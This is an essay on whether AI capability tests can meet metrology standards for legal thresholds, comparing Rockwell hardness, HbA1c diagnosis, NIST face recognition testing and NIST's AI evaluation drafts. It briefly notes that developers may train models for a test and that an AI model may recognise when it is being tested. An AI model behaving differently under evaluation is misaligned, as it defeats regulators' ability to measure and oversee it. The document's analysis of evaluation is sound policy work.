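A quantity can be traceable without having a natural unit, and Rockwell hardness is an example. A machine presses a hard tip into a piece of metal with a set force and measures how deep it goes. Low, Gettings and colleagues point out in *Rockwell Hardness* that hardness in this sense is not a fundamental property of the metal and that there is no independent way to measure it. Industry nevertheless uses it to accept or reject metal products. NIST supplies reference blocks with certified hardness values and uncertainties, and traces the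 force and depth to international units. National institutes also compare their results with one another.

A method-dependent test needs a tightly specified procedure. The official definition of the Rockwell C scale once allowed ranges for some test settings. According to NIST's *hardness standardization*, the international working group on hardness has since developed a definition with exact values. A regulator could likewise make the tasks, prompts, token budget and scoring part of the definition of the quantity an AI test measures. A laboratory that changed the prompts would then depart from the procedure. The analogy is weaker for the inputs. A hardness laboratory can check force and depth separately against national standards. An AI laboratory can count tokens, but it has no standard for task difficulty or the strictness of a judge model.

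To gain a diagnostic threshold, HbA1c needed both an agreed measurement procedure and evidence that the result predicts harm. The DCCT had linked HbA1c to eye damage while ordinary laboratories still disagreed about how to measure it. Laboratories could also agree on a measurement that did not predict a patient's future health. Fructosamine, a measure of glucose attached to proteins in the blood over two to four weeks, shows why evidence that a test predicts harm matters. Commercial tests for it exist, but few studies convincingly connect it to the long-term complications of diabetes, and doctors have no treatment goals for it.

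### What 6.5% predicts

The choice of 6.5% rests mainly on studies of retinal damage. In US survey data from 2005 to 2016, *The Role of Hemoglobin A1C in Diabetes Screening and Diabetic Retinopathy* found that the share of people with diabetes who reported such damage jumped from 11.5% to 18.3% at about this level. Other evidence is less clear. *Thresholds of various glycemic measures for diagnosing diabetes* cites a French study in which the best cut-off was 6.0%, and a study of three populations in which the risk rose steadily with fasting glucose, with no clear threshold. At the 2011 meeting, an epidemiologist from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said this was normal because risk is usually continuous, so any cut-off will misclassify some people. Outcome evidence can show that higher values carry more risk, but people still have to choose the cut-off.

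HbA1c also disagrees with the older glucose tests. In the same survey data, a cut-off of 6.5% caught only 26% of the people whom glucose tests would have diagnosed, although it gave very few false alarms. Whether that is a defect depends on which test better predicts harm. Elizabeth Selvin presented a study that had followed people without a diabetes diagnosis for 15 years and recorded diabetes, heart disease, stroke and death. Adding HbA1c improved predictions based on fasting glucose, but adding fasting glucose did not improve those based on HbA1c. Two AI tests of the same supposed ability may likewise rank models differently, and data on outcomes, rather than the tests' precision, can determine which one a law should use.

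A test that predicts well for a population can still mislead about an individual. Among people with an average glucose of 150 milligrams per decilitre, HbA1c ranged from 5.9% to 7.5%, partly because red cells live longer in some people than in others. People with two copies of the sickle-cell gene cannot get a valid HbA1c result, because they lack the normal form of haemoglobin. A licensing law would act on individual AI models, so it would need to list the cases in which its capability test does not apply.

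### The objection from social science

Construct validity (whether a test measures what it claims to) is probably a harder problem for AI tests than for blood tests. Laboratories could fix every setting, state a narrow uncertainty and agree with one another, and a regulator might still learn little about danger from the score. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind found in social science. In their view, AI capabilities, like ideology and democracy, cannot be observed directly, and people disagree about what they are.

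Wallach and colleagues separate four levels. In the licensing example, the background concept is everything people might mean by "hacking skill". The systematised concept is an explicit definition, such as the ability to break into a company network without human help. The measurement instrument is the tasks and scoring, and the measurement is the result, say 72%. AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. One mathematics benchmark, for instance, starts from an idea of mathematical reasoning that concerns problem-solving, while another starts from one that concerns AI's potential contribution to research. Some scores also correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

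If one legislator thinks dangerous hacking skill means finding unknown software flaws and another thinks it means helping amateurs carry out simple attacks, repeating the tests will not resolve their disagreement. Wallach and colleagues want policymakers, users and affected groups to debate the definition before engineers turn it into a test. That suits legislation well, since the choice of what to regulate is political.

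Perrier (2025) argues in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that what counts as capability depends on the measurement operations and scales people choose, and that a single scale may not exist, because one model can be better at some tasks and worse at others. Suppose model A solves 80% of the tasks on finding software flaws and 40% of those on moving through a network, while model B does the reverse. If the law weights the two groups equally, both models score 60%. If finding flaws gets three quarters of the weight, A scores 70% and B scores 50%, so A reaches the limit in the licensing example and B does not. Even if the laboratory measured all four percentages perfectly, it would not learn which weights are right. Perrier's paper outlines a research programme and reports no experiments, but this point does not depend on data.

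A metrologist could answer that the law should define the quantity, including its weights, as the Rockwell scale does for hardness. That would remove the doubt about what the laboratory measured, but lawmakers would then have to show why that quantity matters.

### Whether outcome evidence would be enough

The history of HbA1c suggests how a regulator could justify using a method-defined score. Doctors did not need a complete theory of diabetes, because they had a reproducible number and evidence that patients with higher numbers came to more harm. Sacks and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosing the disease by high glucose is indirect, since high glucose is a consequence of the underlying disorder and not its cause. A regulator could likewise use a score without settling what "hacking skill" is, provided that the score predicted damage.

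This reply is compatible with the social-science view. Predictive validity, a measure's success in predicting related events outside the test, is one of seven kinds of evidence that Wallach and colleagues recommend. Another, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people use the measure. In the VHA official's example, if health services judged doctors by their patients' HbA1c, doctors might treat frail older people too aggressively and cause dangerously low glucose. An AI threshold could do comparable damage if developers focused on staying below it and neglected risks that the test does not cover.

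The outcome evidence is hard to get. Keller and colleagues, writing for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, list as an open question how well tests before release predict a model's risks and impacts afterwards. They also ask how researchers could reproducibly measure the changes AI causes in the real world.

The DCCT could compare groups of patients, many of whom would develop the complications it was studying. AI regulators have few models to compare, and the harms that worry them most are rare. For example, 2% of models above a limit might cause a serious incident within a year, compared with 1% of those below it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 2,300 models in each group, which is more separate frontier models than any regulator will have.

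Researchers can instead study an intermediate outcome. Keller and colleagues suggest testing whether AI helps people carry out realistic biological laboratory work. Such experiments are called uplift studies and are the subject of a NIST draft. They can use many participants per model and randomly assign them to work with or without AI. However, success in a laboratory task is only a step towards harm, whereas the retinal damage in the DCCT was itself an injury. Someone still has to estimate how often greater ability would lead to an attack. This may be feasible for hacking, because break-ins are common enough to count. Biological attacks should never be common enough to check the estimate, so this approach is weakest for the kind of catastrophe that a capability threshold would be most needed to prevent.

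The link between score and harm also has to last. Doctors can still use results from 1993 because the chemistry of haemoglobin has not changed and patients have little reason to train for the test. AI developers have more reason to train their models for a test, and they replace those models far more often than every nine years, the length of the DCCT, so evidence from one generation might not apply to the next. Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluators must re-examine validity whenever they use a measure in a new context, and that the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes.

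Precision still matters, because errors that differ from one laboratory to another make any relation between scores and harm harder to detect, and researchers can't combine incident data from several countries if 70% means something different in each. NGSP made the DCCT's findings usable in other laboratories by aligning their results with the trial's scale. An AI programme could do the same by choosing a procedure early, even an imperfect one, and keeping it in place while outcome studies run.

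Until those studies exist, a regulator could borrow the VHA's rule and require a different kind of test to confirm any score near the limit. Fasting glucose is a useful check on HbA1c because it does not depend on haemoglobin or the lifespan of red cells. For hacking, the second test could be a trial in which people attack a practice network with the model's help. A second set of questions built on the same definition would probably repeat the first set's errors.

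## Face recognition tests at NIST: an AI measurement with numeric requirements

Face recognition software checks whether two photographs show the same person. Its test scores are closely tied to harm because the errors they measure are often the harm itself. For example, if an identity check accepts a stranger's face, the stranger gets into the account. US federal rules set numeric limits on such errors, and laboratories have established methods for measuring them.

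### Sealed software and unseen photographs

NIST's tests go back to FERET, a programme that built a database of faces and used it to measure progress in face recognition. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* lists several successors, including the Face Recognition Vendor Test, which covered prototypes as well as products on sale. NIST later split that test into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers identity, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), which covers other judgements about a face, such as the person's age.

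Developers send NIST compiled software, which NIST can run without seeing how it works. The software must fit an interface that NIST publishes. NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs that developers never see. The tests are free, repeatable and open to developers worldwide (Hanaoka 2025, *FATE*). *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation Age Estimation* also limits how many milliseconds the software may spend on an image, much as a token budget limits a language model.

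Developers of software that compares pairs of photographs may submit it to NIST once every three months, according to Neurotechnology, a participant. NIST reports results for six kinds of comparison, using visa photographs, mugshots and border-crossing images, among others. In October 2026 its summary table listed 451 algorithms, one per developer.

### Two error rates and one threshold

The software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers describing the face, and gives each pair of templates a similarity score. It declares a match if the score reaches a threshold t. The false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR) are then:

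FMR(t) = pairs of different people scoring t or more ÷ all pairs of different people

FNMR(t) = pairs of the same person scoring below t ÷ all pairs of the same person

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches, so neither rate means much alone. For example, software that matched everybody with everybody would have a false non-match rate of zero.

NIST fixes the false match rate and reports the false non-match rate. In a 2017 test on visa photographs, it made about 10 billion comparisons between different people and about 10,000 between photographs of the same person. For a false match rate of one in a million, NIST sets the threshold so that only the 10,000 highest of the 10 billion different-person scores reach it. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below that threshold.

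The false match rate also depends on which strangers NIST compares. The 2017 test paired people without regard to sex or age, so many pairs were easy to tell apart. In a study of mugshots, NIST compared only people of the same sex and race. The same software will usually have a higher false match rate on pairs like these, so a legal limit has to specify how people are paired.

### Verifying a rate of 1 in 10,000

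Suppose a laboratory must show that a false match rate is at most 1 in 10,000. If the true rate is p and the n comparisons are independent, the chance of seeing no false match is (1 − p)ⁿ. The laboratory can be 95% confident if it sees none in a test large enough to make this chance 5% at the limit:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

Under the "Rule of 3", if a test of n comparisons produces no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. The rule appears in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2020), a document from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology.

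A laboratory could get 30,000 pairs from only 246 people by comparing each person with all the others. But those pairs would not be independent, because one person with a twin or several lookalikes in the group could cause several errors.

The software also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true rate were 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it would get through 30,000 comparisons without a false match only 22% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it would pass 74% of the time. A larger test could allow a few errors and so reject fewer good products.

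### How the error rates have changed

The federal limit on false matches has tightened from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, partly because the technology improved, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. NIST's own tests are stricter, measuring false non-matches at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*.

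Even software far from the top now does well at that setting. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in March 2026 an algorithm in 112th place had a false non-match rate of 1.08% at a false match rate of one in a million. *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that by August the leading algorithms were so close on the established tests that competition had shifted to difficult images and accuracy across demographic groups. The established tests can still show whether each algorithm meets a legal limit, even if they are a poor way to rank the leaders.

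Better data accounts for some of the measured improvement. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found substantially lower false non-match rates on a new dataset with more accurate identity labels. If 0.5% of the pairs labelled as one person show two people, perfect software will appear to miss 0.5% of its matches. When NIST (2021) corrected for unsuitable images, including tattoos of faces and faces printed on T-shirts, the measured miss rates of all the algorithms fell.

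### Who must meet which number

The main federal limits are in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), or SP 800-63-4. The guidelines cover proving an identity, for example by comparing a selfie with a driving licence, and logging in afterwards. According to the previous edition (NIST, 2017), a 2014 law makes NIST responsible for minimum information security requirements for federal systems. According to the main volume of the current edition (Temoshok, Galluzzo and colleagues, 2025), the guidelines concern users of government information systems and are not meant to constrain standards elsewhere, so a private bank can adopt the limits but does not have to.

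| Rule | False matches | False non-matches | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-63-4, proving identity | At most 1 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 100 | Identity services for federal systems |
| SP 800-63-4, logging in | At most 1 in 10,000 in every demographic group | Under 5% (recommended only) | Identity services for federal systems |
| Virginia statute, until July 2026 | No limit stated | At most 2% | State, local and campus police |

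For proving identity, results for any demographic group may be at most 25% worse than for the whole population. If the overall false match rate is 0.0001, no group's rate may exceed 0.000125. In a test of 30,000 comparisons, these rates would produce about 3 and 3.75 false matches, a difference too small to detect. In the mugshot study, NIST made 3 million comparisons between different people for each group. At that size, the same rates would produce about 300 and 375 false matches, a difference of roughly four standard deviations if the comparisons were independent. A small laboratory can check the main limit but probably not the rule on groups.

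Some services also search a database to check whether an applicant has already enrolled under another name. No more than 1 in 1,000 of these searches must wrongly identify someone, and the test database must be at least 90% of the size of the real one. A person must review the result before the service turns an applicant away.

None of these limits requires a test by NIST itself. For identity proofing, the guidelines call for periodic testing by an independent body, such as an accredited laboratory, under the international standard ISO/IEC 19795. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* notes that part of this standard incorporates some of NIST's methods. Under its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the FIDO Alliance accredits biometric laboratories for its own certificates. The vendor iProov (2025) cited such a certificate and tests by another accredited laboratory as evidence that it met SP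 800-63-4. Compliance therefore depends on a method and a limit that several laboratories can use.

### A NIST score in a statute

Virginia was the first state to require by law a NIST evaluation of the face recognition software that police use, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). The version of the law for campus police, in the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, required at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant NIST datasets and "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups. It did not define "minimal" or specify the false match rate at which to measure the 98%.

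State officials had to fill in some of the detail. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) approved algorithms that reached 98% on at least five datasets of paired photographs or three datasets of database searches. For searches, its list refers to results with one candidate and a threshold of zero. At that setting, NIST counts a search as successful if the right person comes first, however low the similarity score. The software also returns a first candidate when the person police are looking for is not in the database, so an algorithm could reach 98% and still name an innocent person in every such search.

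The statute reduced this danger by barring police from citing a match as probable cause for a warrant, although a defendant could use one as evidence of innocence. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating candidate matches as probable cause instead of leads to investigate, according to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026). A stricter limit on misses would not have prevented these arrests.

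Virginia also had trouble keeping the tested version in use. The Virginia State Police's *2022 Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report* (2024) identified its algorithm as RankOne-014 but noted that routine maintenance updated algorithms automatically. The 2025 directive told police to confirm with the vendor that they were using the version that met the threshold. This requirement is weaker than the sealing rule for breath analysers.

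The law expired on 1 July 2026, according to the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026). Its replacement forbids campus police to buy or deploy face recognition unless another statute expressly allows it, and sets no accuracy threshold for them. A low error rate can inform lawmakers when they decide whether to allow it, but they may still object to the surveillance that accurate software makes possible.

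### Age estimation

Shops and websites can use software that estimates a customer's age to keep minors away from alcohol or adult material. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested six such algorithms. NIST notes that recent laws inside and outside the United States include age checks. However, the accuracy limits in SP 800-63-4 apply to recognising people, not to estimating their age.

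NIST's Challenge 25 test has a built-in guard band because the software must judge a customer to be at least 25, some years above the legal age. The lowest false positive rate in May 2026 was 0.017 ± 0.010, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That range is 0.7% to 2.7%, so the result would not show that even the best product met a legal limit of 2%.

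### Conditions outside the test

An algorithm that performs well on NIST's photographs may perform worse at a particular door or counter. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false non-matches depend strongly on image quality. Poor lighting can increase false non-matches for people with dark skin, and a fixed camera can increase them for very tall or short people. Patrick Grother of NIST has shown that low-resolution images can also cause false matches.

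Accuracy also differs between groups in NIST's own tests. Its 2019 study tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images of over 8 million people and found a wide range of differences in most of them. SP 800-63-4 therefore requires identity-proofing services to assess their systems under conditions close to actual use. This resembles the breath-alcohol regime, in which inspectors still check each unit after officials have approved the design.

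The false match rate also covers only impostors who make no effort to look like someone else. Partly for this reason, the volume of NIST's guidelines on logging in allows face recognition only alongside a physical device such as a phone or security key. A separate test measures how often the software accepts a fake, such as a photograph or mask. The limit on that rate for identity proofing is 7%, which is 700 times the permitted false match rate. A capability test has a similar gap if it records how often a model causes harm in ordinary use but not when someone is trying to misuse it.

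### What general-purpose models lack

Face recognition is a narrow task in which the software receives two photographs and returns a score. Unlike a test of "hacking skill", a face recognition test leaves little room for elicitation or for disagreement about what it measures.

NIST also knows most of the right answers from identity records, so it doesn't need a judge model to grade the results. Some tests of general-purpose models have equally clear answers, such as whether the model broke into a practice network. But their evaluators have nothing like NIST's large collection of visa photographs, from which it can draw pairs that resemble those at a real border. They have to choose or invent the tasks, so a 70% success rate on those tasks may not describe hacking in general. Face comparisons also take so little computing that NIST can run billions of them. A hacking task can occupy a model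 for hours, which makes it hard to run the 30,000 trials needed to show that a dangerous failure occurs less than once in 10,000.

The other difficulties come from how developers supply their models. Compiled face recognition software stays the same while NIST holds it, and the test photographs stay on NIST's computers. Many general-purpose models are available only through an online service. The developer can change the service between tests, and the service receives every task the evaluator sends. Developers could give a government laboratory a copy of the weights, but these are valuable and need powerful computers to run. NIST's 2026 AI Technology Evaluation, described in a later section, is an attempt to test other kinds of AI using frozen models and secret test data.

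Having one long-running tester makes face recognition results comparable over time, but it also means that testing stops if that tester stops. In 2020, NIST closed all its tracks to new submissions, as *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) announced. A tester of general-purpose models would also have to replace its tasks as models improve. NIST can make the face test harder with the same photographs by lowering the permitted false match rate. But once a model solves every task in a hacking test, the evaluators need new tasks and must then show that 70% on the new test means the same as 70% on the old one.

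## NIST, metrology institutes and standards bodies since 2023

Identity services for federal systems must meet NIST's accuracy limits for face recognition. NIST's documents on AI in general are all voluntary, and most are still drafts.

| NIST document | Addressed to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (AI 100-1) | Organisations that build or use AI | Final, 2023; revision planned |
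| AI 800-1, misuse risk | Developers of foundation models | Second draft, January 2025 |
| "Zero draft" on testing | Standards committees | Outline, 2025 |
| AI 800-2, automated benchmarks | Technical staff who evaluate AI | Draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-4, monitoring after release | People who monitor AI in use | Published by March 2026 |
| AI 200-2, TEVV-Athlon | Organisations designing their own tests | Draft, August 2026 |
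| SP 2400-801, uplift studies | People who run such studies | Draft, November 2026 |

AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark scores, is the subject of the next section.

### From a risk framework to CAISSI

Organisations that follow the AI Risk Management Framework assign responsibility for risk, work out what harm their AI could do, measure that risk and act on it. They choose their own tests, so two companies can both follow the framework without producing comparable numbers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that the framework does treat being "valid and reliable" as the basis of every other quality of trustworthy AI.

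Later in 2023 the Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute's AI 800-1 gives developers practices for managing the risk that someone deliberately misuses their models, and its *Guidelines* (2024) lists the document as a second public draft. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reported that the new centre would pay more attention to AI's commercial potential but would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. The National (2026) reported that NIST's consortium of outside organisations also dropped "safety" from its name that year. The consortium now has six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

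The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave this work a mandate. Of its more than 90 recommended actions, more than 25 name NIST. These include supporting the science of measuring and evaluating models, maintaining evaluations related to national security, and publishing guidelines so that federal agencies can run their own evaluations (NIST, 2026). The plan is directed at agencies, so it does not oblige developers to submit a model or reach a score. Under the plan, NIST is also to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Risk Management Framework. In March 2026 NIST still listed that revision as future work.

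Most recently, an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the new term covers exactly what US law already defines as AI. The order exempts existing rules and contracts, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

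An "SI system" in a NIST document is therefore any AI system, however weak. The term is easy to misread, because AI companies use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. In metrology, SI already stands for the International System of Units, which underlies NIST's own calibrations. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that some agencies still wrote "AI".

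The centre gained no new legal powers when it was renamed. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It is also charged with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which may make it slow to promote a test that other countries could use to set legal limits.

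### What AI 800-2 asks of an evaluator

The draft AI 800-2 is the closest NIST has come to a written procedure for capability tests. NIST introduced it on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers tests of language models and of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), and divides testing into three stages.

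The first stage is to define the objective and select benchmarks that suit it. In the licensing example, the evaluator has to define "hacking skill" and specify whether the law applies to a model's typical performance or its best. According to the draft, high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour. The evaluator also has to consider whether an automated benchmark is suitable at all. NIST acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective, but regards them as useful when time, expertise or money is short.

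In the second stage, the evaluator designs a protocol, writes the code, runs the test, tracks the results and looks for bugs. The protocol has to balance comparability between models, similarity to real conditions, cost, and the effort to get the best performance out of each model. These aims often conflict. The draft recommends that evaluators document their settings, and it discusses checking how much the results depend on those settings.

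In the third stage, analysis and reporting, the evaluator estimates the uncertainty, shares the details of the test and qualifies any claims. NIST suggests reporting results for individual items as well as the total. It describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. An evaluator could properly claim that a model solved 72% of a named set of tasks with a stated prompt and token budget, but would need evidence beyond the test to claim that the model has reached 72% of human hacking skill.

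The draft's statistical advice draws on NIST's guide to measurement uncertainty, so metrology has already influenced AI testing. The advice identifies two sources of variation, chance in the model's answers and the choice of test items, which add together. The draft also warns that prompt format and conditions in the task environment may shift the result without being included in the uncertainty calculation. This omission is serious for legal use. If a laboratory reports 72% ± 2 points, but a reasonable change of prompt would move the score by 6 points, the stated range is too narrow for deciding whether the model is over a limit of 70%.

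NIST meant its draft AI 800-2 as guidance for many kinds of test, so the document leaves open some choices that a regulation would have to settle. For example, it treats the number of attempts per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Two laboratories could follow the draft carefully, choose different prompts and numbers of attempts, and get different scores for the same model, though their reports would at least help a regulator find out why. Under the five conditions for a regulatory-grade test, the draft helps a laboratory define the quantity it measures and state some of the uncertainty, but it supplies no reference standard.

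The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to cover evaluation for certification, since insurers and people checking regulatory compliance increasingly use evaluation results. The request is reasonable because certification requires a yes-or-no decision on questions that a research report could leave open.

NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of the January draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance in July 2026 that builds on the draft and still links to it.

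### The objection that accuracy is not enough

The Princeton researchers approve of the draft's structure but object that it concentrates on accuracy. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but an overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. The measure combined consistency between attempts, robustness to changed conditions and the models' ability to predict their own failures. The researchers used few benchmarks and call their findings preliminary.

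A model's consistency could affect whether it crosses a legal threshold. Suppose that model A always solves the same 70 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 30, while model B has a 70% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both have an expected score of 70%. Model A's score never changes between runs, but model B's has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If a task counts as solved when at least one of five attempts succeeds, model A still scores 70%, but model B's expected score rises to 99.8%.

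Which model is worse depends on the harm that lawmakers have in mind. A hospital would probably prefer model A, since its staff could learn which tasks to keep away from it. Model B is more useful to a criminal who can keep trying. The researchers recommend reliability targets like those for aircraft systems, which suit AI that people depend on. A model's low reliability at a dangerous task may give little protection, so a law would need to state how many attempts count.

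Any legal procedure should vary the test conditions, as the researchers propose. They reworded instructions without changing the meaning, altered data formats and made tools fail, much like the disturbance tests for breath analysers. Agents often coped with the failed tools but went wrong when the instructions were reworded. The researchers also found that wrong answer keys distort some measures more than others. For example, an agent that confidently gives a correct answer looks overconfident if the key marks it as wrong. When they used only tasks with verified answers, nearly every agent appeared better at predicting its own failures.

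### A common vocabulary and a slow route to a standard

NIST is also trying to start an international standard on AI testing. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", preliminary texts to hand over to standards committees. NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes a zero draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

The outline separates terms that AI researchers often mix up. Evaluation is the broadest: any documented judgement of how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one way to evaluate, and it requires a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Verification checks a product against its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of a particular use. An AI model could pass verification because it scores below a legal limit and still fail validation for use in a hospital. (In legal metrology, by contrast, an inspector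 verifies the measuring instrument.)

The standard would contain little technical detail because, according to NIST, the field is developing too fast. In the outline, NIST also acknowledges that some properties cannot be evaluated with the rigour that high-assurance work requires, that many findings will only be probabilities, and that results hold only for a limited time. A regulator looking for a test to put into law would find only a framework for choosing one.

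NIST's text would first go to INCITS/AI, which represents the United States in SC 42, the international committee on AI run jointly by ISO and IEC. If SC 42 took up the proposal, its members would negotiate the final wording, and NIST would have no more influence than any other contributor. As of March 2026, NIST had published the outline but not yet the full draft. ISO standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication.

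SC 42 already has some standards on testing. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and sets out measures such as accuracy and ways to compare results statistically. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 adapts general software-testing standards to AI systems. Both help engineers plan and describe a test, but neither specifies a hacking test with fixed tasks and scoring. ISO/IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The EU's AI Act gives European harmonised standards a stronger role, which a later section describes.

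### Tests built to order

NIST's newer documents cover more kinds of evaluation, but some move further from a single procedure. AI 200-2 sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the result as a "TEVV-Athlon", a set of events and tools that produce data on whatever the organisation wants to measure. Comments closed on 6 October. This approach would suit a bank choosing a chatbot, but a legal threshold requires every laboratory to measure the same thing.

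NIST also keeps an online catalogue called the Metrology Center. A visitor can look up, for example, Cohen's kappa, which shows how far two human graders agree after allowing for chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of items on which the graders agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 90% of items and chance alone would give 50%, κ is 0.8. Anyone may propose a new entry to the catalogue, and the review is public. NIST warns that an entry does not mean it has endorsed or validated the method, so the catalogue is unlike its certified hardness blocks. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive test data and is closer to NIST's face recognition tests.

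AI 800-4 covers the monitoring of models after release. NIST compiled it from practitioner workshops and a literature review, so it mainly describes current practice and the difficulties of monitoring. Monitoring could eventually supply the evidence about outcomes that a legal threshold needs, if it recorded which models had contributed to which incidents.

The uplift draft may be more useful for setting a threshold, because uplift studies can measure something closer to harm than benchmarks can. NIST opened the draft for comment from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). If researchers agreed on how to run these studies, they could compare uplift from different models and check whether benchmark scores predict it.

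### The metrology institutes

NIST is unusual in having both a centre for testing frontier models and the laboratories that maintain a country's physical standards. In the UK, the AI Security Institute tests models and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) is responsible for measurement standards. NPL now has a Centre for AI Measurement, with a launch event on 10 November 2026. Its budget is £10.5 million for April 2026 to March 2030, or about £2.6 million a year. That could pay for work on uncertainty and reference methods, but it would soon run out if the centre also ran large numbers of expensive agent tests. NPL has no power to make developers take part.

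France combined expertise in metrology and AI evaluation in INESIA, the national AI evaluation institute that the government set up in 2025. Its members include the national cybersecurity agency, the research institute Inria and LNE, which certifies measuring instruments. LNE has also offered voluntary certification for AI since 2021. The certificate covers a company's process for designing, evaluating and maintaining its systems, but it gives no measured value that a regulator could compare with a limit.

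EURAMET, the European association of national metrology institutes, has included uncertainty in AI testing as topic SRT-s20 in a research call. The call imposes no duties on developers, and such projects usually take about three years. But it addresses a gap in AI 800-2. Metrologists have long experience in combining errors from different sources into one stated range, though less in measuring something that may recognise the test.

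### What laboratory accreditation would add

A regulator could also set requirements for the laboratory. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. It requires a laboratory to be impartial, employ competent staff, use suitable methods, evaluate measurement uncertainty, keep records and check its results, for instance against those of other laboratories. An accreditation body sends assessors to examine the laboratory's work and then lists the specific tests that the accreditation covers. NIST runs an accreditation programme called NVLAP. The standard is voluntary in itself, but laws and contracts often require it.

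Accreditation covers only the tests listed in its scope. A laboratory accredited for ordinary software testing cannot use that accreditation to vouch for a test of hacking skill, just as one accredited for breath analysers cannot use it to vouch for a DNA test. No laboratory appears to have announced accreditation for capability tests of frontier models.

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a government institute could write down one hacking test in full, validate it and apply for accreditation for that test alone. If a laboratory can't trace a result to physical units, the standard accepts traceability to another suitable reference, including a clearly described method that is accepted as fit for purpose and supported by comparisons. The NGSP scale for glycated haemoglobin shows how well such a reference can work. If a testing laboratory can't calculate uncertainty rigorously, it may estimate it from theory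 or experience.

The assessors would examine whether the laboratory followed the method competently and whether the method suited its stated purpose. They would not settle whether a score of 70% is dangerous, but they might find hidden faults like those that invalidated years of breath tests in Massachusetts. A laboratory that changed its tasks every few months would find it hard to keep its accreditation, since each important change could need fresh validation. Accreditation bodies sometimes grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory modify its methods within agreed bounds, and AI testing would probably need one.

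### Access, evidence and the timing of standards

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, has argued that access to a model is not evidence about it. CAISI's agreements illustrate the difference. According to NIST, CAISI's memoranda of understanding give it privileged access to models before and after release, allow it to try to break their safeguards, and provide for confidential sharing of the results. A laboratory needs access to test a model, but a court would also need to know how the laboratory tested it and how uncertain the result was. If the report is confidential, a developer's competitor or an outside expert may be unable to check either.

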